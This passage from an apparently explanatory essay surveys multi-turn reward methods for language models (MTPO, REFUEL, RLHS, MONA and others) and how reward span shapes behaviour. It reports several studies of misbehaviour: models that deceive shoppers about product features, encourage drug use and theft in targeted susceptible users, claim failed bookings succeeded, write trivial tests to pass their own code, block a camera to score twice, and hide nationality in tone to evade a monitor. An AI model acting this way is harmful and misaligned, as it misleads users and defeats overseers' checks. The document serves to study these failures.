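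MTPO turns these comparisons into a target for each response with a Q-value that involves two policies. With $\pi$ for the policy that writes the response and finishes the conversation, and $\pi'$ for the policy it competes against, the definition is:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(s_{H+1}\succ\pi') - \beta\sum_{k=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)[s_k]\;\Big|\;s_h,y_h\Big]$$

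The term $P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers this finished conversation to one held by $\pi'$. The sum is the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy, summed over the remaining turns. Unusually, $\pi'$ starts its own conversation from the first turn instead of continuing from the state $s_h$, so a response is compared with conversations that never passed through that state.

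This matters most when a conversation has already gone wrong. Suppose a teacher has told a student that class discussions are a waste of time. One possible next message leads to a conversation worth 1 point and another to a conversation worth 3, while a typical fresh conversation is worth 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge comparing the two continuations prefers the better one 88% of the time. Against a fresh conversation, they win about 0.7% and 4.7% of the time, a gap of only four percentage points. MTPO therefore puts little weight on the choice between the two messages and a lot on the dismissive remark, which cut the teacher's chance of winning from about 50% to below 5%.

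In each round, the policy competes against itself, so $\pi'$ is the current policy $\pi_t$. With $\eta$ for the step size, the new policy is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)}$$

Shani and colleagues prove that the gain over a whole conversation breaks down into gains at single turns, so improving each response separately is enough. They also prove that the policy converges to one that no other policy beats on average, with a bound on the remaining distance that is inversely proportional to the number of rounds. The proof assumes probabilities that can be adjusted separately in every state, which no language model has. The practical version trains a second network to estimate the value of the conversation at each turn, and multiplies the resulting advantage by the gradient of the response's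 log-probability. A variant, MTPO-τ, trains the policy against a blend of the current and reference policies.

To test these methods, Shani and colleagues built a task called Education Dialogue. Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, wrote conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing how the student prefers to learn. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models to play the two parts. Gemini Ultra also compared pairs of conversations, using written criteria such as clear explanation and encouragement of questions.

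They trained two kinds of baseline that reward one response at a time. In both, the policy writes two alternative responses at the same point. For one baseline, a model judges the responses directly by their likely effect on the conversation. For the other, the conversation continues to the end from each response, and the judge compares the results. The table gives the share of 1,000 comparisons in which Gemini Ultra preferred the first method, with the direct-judgment baseline as "single-turn RLHF":

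| Comparison | 770-million-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 95.1% result reflects two changes, because MTPO-τ both rewards whole conversations and learns from comparisons against its own current play. Multi-turn RLHF changes only the span of the reward and keeps an ordinary reward model, so the effect of the longer episode alone is closer to 82% for the larger model and 54.8%, barely above chance, for the smaller one.

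The baseline that continues conversations to the end appeared only in a larger comparison that used a weaker judge, Flan-T5 XL. Multi-turn RLHF beat it 59% of the time, and MTPO-τ beat it 63% of the time. It also lost narrowly, 48.5% to 51.5%, to the baseline that judges responses directly. This is surprising because the continuation baseline's labels came from real continuations. Shani and colleagues suggest that an estimate of how a conversation will go becomes biased once training changes the policy that would finish it.

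All the judges were language models. Gemini Ultra generated the data, supplied the training preferences and scored the outcome, so the experiment shows how well each method learned one model's preferences. The trained models were also tiny by current standards, and they taught simulated students. In another test, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. Standard reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 from comparisons alone. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF both learned from a model of the preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2.

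### Learning from its own conversations

Rewarding the whole conversation doesn't help much if the training conversations differ from those the model will have in deployment. Training on logged histories causes the covariate shift mentioned earlier, because a deployed model has to build on its own answers, and the mismatch can compound. If each of the model's turns has a 5% chance of taking the conversation outside what the logs cover, about 40% of conversations will have gone outside it after ten turns.

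*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured how far a student coding agent drifted from the expert model it had been trained to imitate. Each model produced 50 attempts at ten programming problems. The study converted the histories of these attempts into numerical vectors and computed the distance between the two sets at each turn. The distance dipped until around turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept climbing. The classic remedy for this drift is DAgger, a 2011 method that trains the learner on the situations its own behavior produces.

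REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, applies the same idea to conversations and rewards each turn with its Q-value. The current policy holds a conversation with a simulated user. The trainers then pick a random turn $h$, return to that point, and let the policy write a second response and finish the conversation again. The two responses, $y_h$ and $y'_h$, follow the same earlier turns, and each has its own continuation. A reward model scores both finished conversations.

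The update rule comes from asking for the policy that maximizes the Q-value while staying close to the current policy $\pi_t$. The solution has a known form, where $Z(s_h)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h \mid s_h) = \frac{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h)}}{Z(s_h)}$$

Computing $Z(s_h)$ would require a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms for the two sampled responses and subtracting removes it:

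$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'_h \mid s_h)}\right) = Q^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h) - Q^{\pi_t}(s_h,y'_h)$$

The Q-values on the right are unknown, but their difference equals the average difference between the two final rewards. REFUEL therefore adjusts the policy so that the left side predicts the reward differences as closely as possible. In the currency example, suppose $y_h$ is the question and $y'_h$ the direct answer. The two final rewards differ by −1 if the user in the second conversation meant US dollars and by +5 if they meant Canadian dollars. The average is +2, which is the difference between the Q-values of 8 and 6. With $\eta = 0.5$, the update multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5 \times 2}$, raising the probability of asking from 50% to 73%.

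The method needs a simulated user, since trainers can't rewind a real person to a point before the first response. Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B in that role and trained the much smaller Llama-3-8B. They also ran REBEL, the single-turn method from which REFUEL borrows its update, under different conditions. This lets us separate the effect of practicing on the model's own histories from the effect of rewarding every turn for the final outcome. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Llama-3-8B, and the entries are win rates in percent:

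| Histories in training | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Last only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Logged | Any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Last only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Any turn (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

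Each change alone adds about 2.7 points to the average, and together they add about 5. Win rates tend to decline over the conversation when the model trains only on the last turn of logged histories, and they rise with REFUEL. The trained 8B model overtook Llama-3.1-70B at turns 4 and 5. With 500 test conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the pattern across turns is more reliable than any single gap.

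In another experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions in order from existing datasets, so no answer could change the next question. The reward still came at the end, and early answers still affected it because later ones had to build on them. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4% for training only the last turn on the model's own histories. Rewarding every turn on logged histories won only about 34%. A longer reward span can therefore make a model much worse if the histories are not the model's own.

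Work from 2025 and 2026 complicates both parts of this recipe. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) studies student models that learn from a teacher model. According to the paper, a student that trains only on its own histories can drift so far that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable, so the best histories lie between the student's own and the teacher's.

The reward model can also be worse at judging whole conversations than the formulation assumes. *MUSIC* (2025) found that standard preference datasets mostly contrast conversations that differ in the final turn, which hinders reward models in judging a conversation as a whole. Such a model reads the entire transcript, but its score may depend mostly on the last response. The incentivized episode would then formally cover the whole conversation, but training would put little pressure on the early turns.

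### Later turns inside the reward

The methods described so far train on conversations that run to their end. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, a November 2025 technical note by Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues at Meta, showed that trainers can keep the ordinary single-response update and still reward the rest of the conversation. It presented the first version of the Iterative Policy Optimization method, which appeared above as an example of a learned forecast. The ICLR 2026 abstract *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* is almost certainly a later stage of the same work. It makes the same argument in nearly the same words, but allows other algorithms in place of PPO and adds experiments.

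The note's motivating case is an assistant that suggests messages to a business chatting with a customer. The business can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The reward is 1 if the customer does what the business hoped, such as buying something, and 0 otherwise. As in the previous section, trainers fit an estimate of $Q^{\pi}$ to logged conversations, use it as the reward in ordinary single-response training, and deploy the trained model to collect new logs.

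In the notation of this section, the update for one message is:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, y_h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h)$$

The bandit update is $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Using $Q^{\pi}$ in place of $r$ changes only the meaning of the factor in front, so existing software for single-response training can run either update without modification. The Q-value is the average of the final score over everything that follows $y_h$, so if $Q^{\pi}$ is accurate, the update that uses it equals, on average, the whole-conversation gradient at the moment training starts. We therefore can't tell the length of the episode from the update formula. Two training runs can use the same update code even if a customer's purchase an hour later affects the model in only one of them.

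Repetition also matters. If the trainers fit the reward model once and never deploy the new policy, the reward model's scores remain predictions about an older policy's conversations, and the new policy's effects can't correct them. Shani and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their baseline with continued conversations.

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is an elaborate example of a single fit. Its models practice role-played negotiations and other social situations. An earlier system, *Sotopia-RL* (2025), had a language model read a finished dialogue and divide the overall score among the messages. Feng and colleagues instead rebuild the dialogue with different subsets of the model's messages, have models finish each version twice, and average the final scores.

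A message's reward is its Shapley value, the average amount it raises the expected score over all the orders in which the messages could be added. Suppose a dialogue has two messages, and the expected score is 4 with neither, 5 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 8 with both. The first message raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 4 if it is added second, for an average of 2.5. The second raises it by 0 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, for an average of 1.5. The two values add up to the total gain of 4.

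Feng and colleagues then fit a reward model to these values and use it to train on single messages. With GPT-4o as both partner and grader, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goals in 14 hard scenarios, against 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. Every reward summarizes simulated conversations, but the reward model receives no information about what happens after the trained model's own message, so by the causal test the episode ends with that message.

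The Meta group's revised paper shows how much the repeated version adds. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, negotiate against a copy of itself in six settings, with four rounds of 400 logged conversations each. Their short-sighted comparison method treats every message as an independent decision and gives it no credit for later rewards. Scores are the average reward on unseen scenarios, which a discount of 0.9 per turn reduces for slow deals:

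| Negotiation | Before training | Short-sighted training | Training on Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist sale price | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five issues | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

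When price is the only issue, short-sighted training achieves almost all of the gain. Later consequences matter more when the parties can trade one issue against another. The camping task is an exception, where a multi-turn method that uses only agreement or failure as feedback did best, at 0.54. The discount favors quick deals, but the quality of the final deals also improved in all six settings. The results average only three training runs, and the partner was always a language model.

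### Long histories with one-step rewards

Training can also do the reverse, using data from long interactions but rewarding a single step. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to write a program, see one failed test and try again. A reference model first generates sixteen records for each problem, each with up to three attempts. The trainers keep the records that contain at least one correct program, discard problems that are too easy and cut the records into partial histories. During reinforcement learning, the model reads a partial history and writes one program, without continuing the interaction. Its reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes.

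Rewarding only the next step seems risky, because a bad program could spoil later attempts. Chen and colleagues rely on a property called one-step recoverability. However bad a program is, an ideal programmer could still write a correct one at the next attempt, so a mistake costs at most the reward for one step. Formally, the advantage of any action under the best policy lies between −1 and 0:

$$-1 \le Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) \le 0$$

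The analysis also covers covariate shift, which arises because the stored histories come from the reference model rather than the trained policy. If the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy never exceeds $\eta$, then the performance loss from optimizing single steps on these histories is at most of order $T\sqrt{\eta}$, where $T$ is the number of attempts. The average reward per attempt can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the trained policy stays very close to the reference. Ignoring the constant, eight attempts would need $\eta$ below about 0.016.

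The method did better in experiments than this bound guarantees. After repeated attempts on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the share of problems solved rose from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 8B and from 22.7% to 31.7% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. By the fourth attempt, a Qwen3 model trained this way had solved 34.9%, compared with 30.5% and 33.1% for two published models trained on whole sequences of attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison because those models had different training data. Models trained with the method also kept improving through eight revisions, although their training histories had at most three attempts.

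The episode here is one program and its test results, no matter how long the history in the prompt is. The filter uses later success to select which histories stay in the data. But no update rewards the earlier program for making that success possible, and the reference model wrote that program anyway.

Other results suggest that one-step rewards are often enough in conversations too. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies math problems that a user reveals piece by piece. Models tend to stick with reasoning from their early, incomplete answers, and a GPT-4o analysis traced more than 70% of the errors to previous responses. Training only the final response on stored histories raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 63.8% to 80.3%. Adding a reward for answers that the model would assign high probability to if it had the whole problem at once raised accuracy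 to 85.7%.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) found that, when training the response at one turn, judging the conversation up to that turn worked as well as also judging the later turns. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that adding a few synthetic multi-turn conversations to the training data narrows the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance by up to 12%. This method adds earlier context but doesn't need a reward that covers more turns.

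These findings are compatible with the gains from rewarding whole conversations. In the math study, the user provides all the information regardless of what the model says, and in programming, the model can repair a failed attempt. In a conversation with a customer, an early response can change what the user reveals, and the model may be unable to repair a mistake. In the version of the currency example where 40% of users leave when asked a question, no later message can win them back. One-step recoverability therefore fails, and only a reward given after those users leave can reflect the harm done by the question.

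### Rewards that reach part of the way

Some recent methods combine the final reward for a conversation with quicker feedback on individual parts of it. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) rewards each stretch of the model's behavior based on both the user's next reaction and the verified result of the task. *MICA* combines the reward for the current turn with the rewards from the rest of the dialogue. Both approaches assign credit more precisely, but the episode still lasts until the end of the conversation. The final outcome can influence the update as long as it carries any weight in a response's reward.

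Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, cut the span itself. Their model chats with a simulated user, and the immediate reward for a message is higher the less likely the user is to end the conversation. To include later effects, the trainers try several replies at each turn and continue the conversation from each. Following every branch to the end would be too expensive. With four replies per turn, an eight-turn conversation would have 65,536 endings. They therefore follow the branches for only a limited number of further turns, which depends on the current turn $i$ and the maximum length $L$:

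$$l_i = \mathrm{round}\big(\gamma \ln(L - i + 1)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a setting that scales the look-ahead, and isn't a discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$ and $L = 10$, the first message looks two turns ahead, the seventh looks one turn ahead and the tenth looks no further than the user's immediate reaction. The reward for a message is then a weighted average of its immediate reward and the average reward at the ends of the branches:

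$$r'_i = \omega\,r_i + (1-\omega)\,\bar{r}_{i+l_i}$$

Each message therefore has its own incentivized episode, which moves forward with the conversation. If the first message annoys the user so mildly that the effect shows only at turn 6, that message's reward doesn't reflect the damage. Later messages do get lower rewards, but training compares each of them only with alternatives that share the same history. The damage lowers the rewards of all these alternatives, so it mostly cancels out. Doubling $\gamma$ would extend the first message's episode to five turns ahead without changing the form of the update or the reward for any single reaction.

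## What longer reward spans teach a model

When a reward covers more of what follows a response, training can penalize harm that appears later. But it also rewards the model for influencing events and people before the reward arrives, including the person who gives the rating. Researchers have found both effects, mostly with simulated users.

### Rating advice after its outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer can't see the features, so they have to ask about them before buying one product or none. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature has a utility of −1. If the product is suitable, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest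 suitable product cost $400 gets 0.8.

In ordinary RLHF, the rater judges the conversation when it ends and must guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot's own claims influence that guess. Liang and colleagues express the problem with two values. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the chat, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U(s,z)$ the utility of whatever a customer in that state of mind goes on to do:

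$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b$ describes the customer's beliefs, which the chat can change, and $P$ describes a simulator's view of the facts, which it can't.

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the foresight value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, while the hindsight value is −1. Training on foresight therefore rewards a lie that training on hindsight would punish.

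In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model plays the customer, makes the purchase and simulates the result before a judge compares two conversations. Llama-3.1-70B was both simulator and judge, and the trained chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero, and the Llama-2 chatbot falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution. When they were trained with hindsight, both measures rose. Satisfaction and utility were closest when the judge received complete information about the products, rather than only what a buyer would discover.

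Liang and colleagues then tested the Llama-3 chatbots on 200 people, who chose questions from a menu and read answers the chatbots had written beforehand. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

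A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no difference between the two chatbots. The effect also carried over to hallucination tests unrelated to shopping, where average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

By Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode here extends past the chat to the simulated purchase, because that purchase happens before the judge decides and affects the label. The episode ends when the simulation ends, so if the simulator never makes a television break down after a year, no update can favor a chatbot that warns about poor reliability.

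### A long-term reward for a small part of the system

Rewards for whole conversations are scarcer than rewards for single responses, and rewards for a month of use are scarcer still. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) therefore use short-term feedback to train most of the system and long-term feedback to train one small choice on top.

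The chat experiment trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The model's prompt specified their weights, either 80% for harmlessness and 20% for helpfulness or the reverse. A second Llama-2 played a user, either a child or an expert, who asked follow-up questions and rated each response. After five turns, Llama-3-70B judged whether this user would be satisfied with the whole conversation, giving 0 or 1. Only a small separate network, which chose the weights for each type of user, learned from this final score.

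The network's choices led to the highest satisfaction over five turns. Optimizing the rating of each response could make the conversation worse, because some responses were acceptable as answers but harmful over the five turns. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer span, because the network could treat children and experts differently, while each fixed weighting suited only one group.

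Rastogi and colleagues worked through an example with 50 parameters, 49 of which were learned well from short-term feedback. Learning the last one took 98% less long-term data than learning all 50 from scratch. The reduction was still about 88% after counting the short-term data.

They also simulated whether users return. A language model recommended food to 1,500 simulated users, and after every ten responses a formula turned the relevance and variety of its recommendations into a weekly return rate. The model's least random setting gave the most relevant responses but a low return rate. A network that chose the amount of randomness for each group of users came close to the best possible return rate. Because a formula determined the return rate, the experiment shows that the algorithm can find what the formula rewards, but provides no evidence about why real people come back.

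Neither experiment applies the long-term reward to the log-probability of any sentence. The language model's incentivized episode is still one response, while the network that adjusts the model has an episode of five turns or a simulated week.

### Users who can be talked into a good rating

A longer span helps only if the final rating is better than the early one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when users reward bad behavior. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in four settings. Users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of a harmful habit, asked about politics, tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, or wondered whether to try something risky.

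The user model rated every response from 1 to 10, and each conversation's score was the average of its ratings. The top sixteenth of conversations became good examples and the bottom sixteenth bad ones. Training raised the probability of every response in the good examples and lowered it for every response in the bad ones. The first response in a conversation thus got credit for the second response's rating, so the incentivized episode was the whole conversation.

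Within a few rounds, the therapy model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, and the booking model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In the setting with risky choices, where a user might ask whether online bingo was a safe way to relax, the model could gain from a longer reward span. Simulated users who tried the risky activity reported a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it.

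The model also learned to tell users apart. When only 2% of therapy users rated harmful encouragement highly, it gave those users harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. In a version where both types of user opened the conversation identically, the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

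Standard tests for toxicity and flattery mostly failed to detect the change. Discarding the conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking model from lying, but the booking model then learned to talk users out of booking.

The 2024 experiment used a small model that is now several generations old, and the researchers built the bad ratings into the simulation. It is also weak evidence that longer episodes cause harm. Conversations in the therapy and politics settings had only one response each, so the harm there came from the ratings, not from a longer span. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm over one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better algorithms to make long-range manipulation more effective.

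More recent evidence comes from real conversations with language models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines interactions that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs or decisions. In every category studied, interactions where this potential was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up among their ratings than the average for all interactions. The study didn't train a model on these ratings, so it doesn't show that doing so would lead to manipulation. But it makes the premise of the 2024 experiment, that some users reward responses that are bad for them, much more credible.

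### Rewarding each step on a forecast

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes cutting the reward span to one step to address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Such plans are harder for people to spot, and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

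MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies the gradient for step $i$ by all the rewards from that step onward. MONA multiplies it by the reward for that step alone, which has two parts:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

The term $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without observing the step's consequences. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful.

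In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that was rewarded for passing them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Suppose valid tests earn 1 point, whether thorough or trivial, and the program earns 1 point for passing, which it does on 60% of thorough tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with an average of 1.6 points for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones. If the model writes each kind half the time, the average update is $(2 \times 0.5 - 1.6 \times 0.5)/2 = +0.1$ toward trivial tests. MONA leaves out the program's later reward and credits the step with 1 point either way, so the average update is zero.

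The researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to program badly so that training had room to improve it. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but simple tests, and its programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. Both versions received the same feedback, but the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and did better on the separate tests.

In the second MONA experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it 100% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant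 and skeptically for an English one. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, and its penalties stayed near zero. With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

In the third environment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports rates from data the MONA team released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

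The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating the approval for a rewritten application by having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through tone, and the hacking returned. Each step still had its own reward, but the reward for the rewrite now depended on the decision that followed, so the incentivized episode included that decision.

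MONA agents don't optimize the total measured reward, so they almost always get less of it. They also won't learn excellent strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would probably have rejected it. The developers meant MONA for systems far more capable than people and didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacks people could usually find and fix.

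Heath measured another drawback by replacing the perfect overseer with one learned from examples. The best version never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a realistic overseer can keep MONA's safety without losing most of its performance.

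RLHS and MONA appear to give opposite advice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that hindsight feedback addresses hacking within a single step, such as flattery or a false claim about a television. MONA can't fix this, because an agent trained with it can still gain approval by misleading the overseer about the step itself. For very capable models, they would keep MONA's forecast-based approval and use other methods against single-step hacking.

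I think much of the disagreement comes down to whether the model can influence the later evidence.

A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so waiting until the buyer finds out makes the reward more accurate. The agents in the MONA experiments could write the tests, block the camera or slant the summary that the later reward depended on, so a longer span gave them more ways to exploit the reward. A real user's satisfaction falls between these cases, because it reflects both how things turned out and what the model has led the user to believe.

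### Feedback that arrives after the chat

Companies that run chatbots can collect signals that arrive long after a response. How far these signals extend the incentivized episode depends on which responses are credited for them.

A thumbs-up usually rates one response. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The company did not explain in either of its two accounts how it turned thumbs into a reward. If training credits only the rated response, a thumbs-up on the third message does not reinforce the first, even if the first put the user in a good mood. The episode then covers fewer messages than the chat, but it can last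 longer, because a user may follow some advice and return days later to rate it.

Companies also use feedback to decide which model to release. In an A/B test, some users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI ran such a test before the April update, comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test users seemed to like the new model, and the company launched it although some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off.

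*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an online essay, compares an A/B test to a step of reinforcement learning, since in both a change goes ahead only if it improves the objective. The credit goes to the whole model, and so to every response it gave during the test. If the test lasts two weeks and counts returning users, a response on the first day can help its model win by bringing someone back on the tenth.

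Deciding whether to launch a new version is the kind of extra selection that Carlsmith warned could lengthen the episode, though he doubted that it matters much compared with gradient descent. Each decision carries at most one bit of information, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, besides testing many smaller adjustments. Reinforcement learning, by comparison, scores every response it trains on. But a single launch decision can matter a great deal if the new version differs strongly in one trait, as the April update did.

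Whether users come back is a signal with an even longer delay. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a New York Times investigation found that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success for ChatGPT. Neither account establishes that OpenAI uses return rates in the model's gradient updates.

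A trainer who rewarded a model when users came back would have to choose what to credit. Suppose someone chats on Monday and Thursday and comes back the following Monday. Crediting only Thursday's responses would give an episode of about four days. Crediting both chats would give the first Monday's responses an episode of a week, and a visit seven days later could more strongly reinforce flattery in them. A system like that of Rastogi and colleagues would credit only the choice of settings, and the language model's own episode would stay at one response.

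A chatbot with memory keeps notes about a user and reads them in later chats. Memory gives the model more information about the user, but it is not a reward. In the therapy experiment of Williams and colleagues, the model identified susceptible users from traits listed in a memory section of the prompt. In a variant where the only difference was the user's favorite color, it learned that users who liked red were susceptible and those who liked blue were not. OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in ChatGPT, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

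Memory also lets one chat affect the next, much as the agent in Carlsmith's thought experiment can pay the next day's agent. A response that persuades a user to trust the chatbot may go into the notes and raise ratings for weeks. If each chat's reward multiplies only the gradients of its own responses, the plain policy gradient gives the earlier response no credit for those later ratings. An A/B test could still reward it, because users normally keep the same version throughout, so a version that builds trust early gets higher ratings later in the test. Regularly moving users between versions would spread that benefit across both, much as context swapping did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

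### Long episodes and goals beyond them

A model that influences what a user does later may not have a goal beyond the episode. In the bingo example, training rewarded the whole conversation, so a model that sought a better rating by encouraging the user to play was pursuing a goal within the episode. If training had rewarded each response separately, a model that did the same thing for the later rating would have had a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense. An observer who saw only the conversation couldn't tell these cases apart.

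Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model that its developers have given a particular character may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Their method, MONA, removes one source of pressure toward long-range plans, but a model can have such plans for other reasons.

Suppose a company does reward weekly returns. One model flatters a user on Monday to bring the user back by Sunday. Another does so to make the user depend on it for years. Both may behave identically during the week and earn the same reward, but only the second has a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith's test with gold coins suggests separating them by offering each model a response that would probably lose the user this week but make a lasting attachment more likely. A model whose only goal is this week's return would turn it down.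 If the trainers wrongly assumed that the episode ended with the chat, they might test whether the model would accept a worse rating now for a return on Friday, and mistake a habit their own reward had taught for a hidden long-term goal.

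## Scoring a response against others in its group

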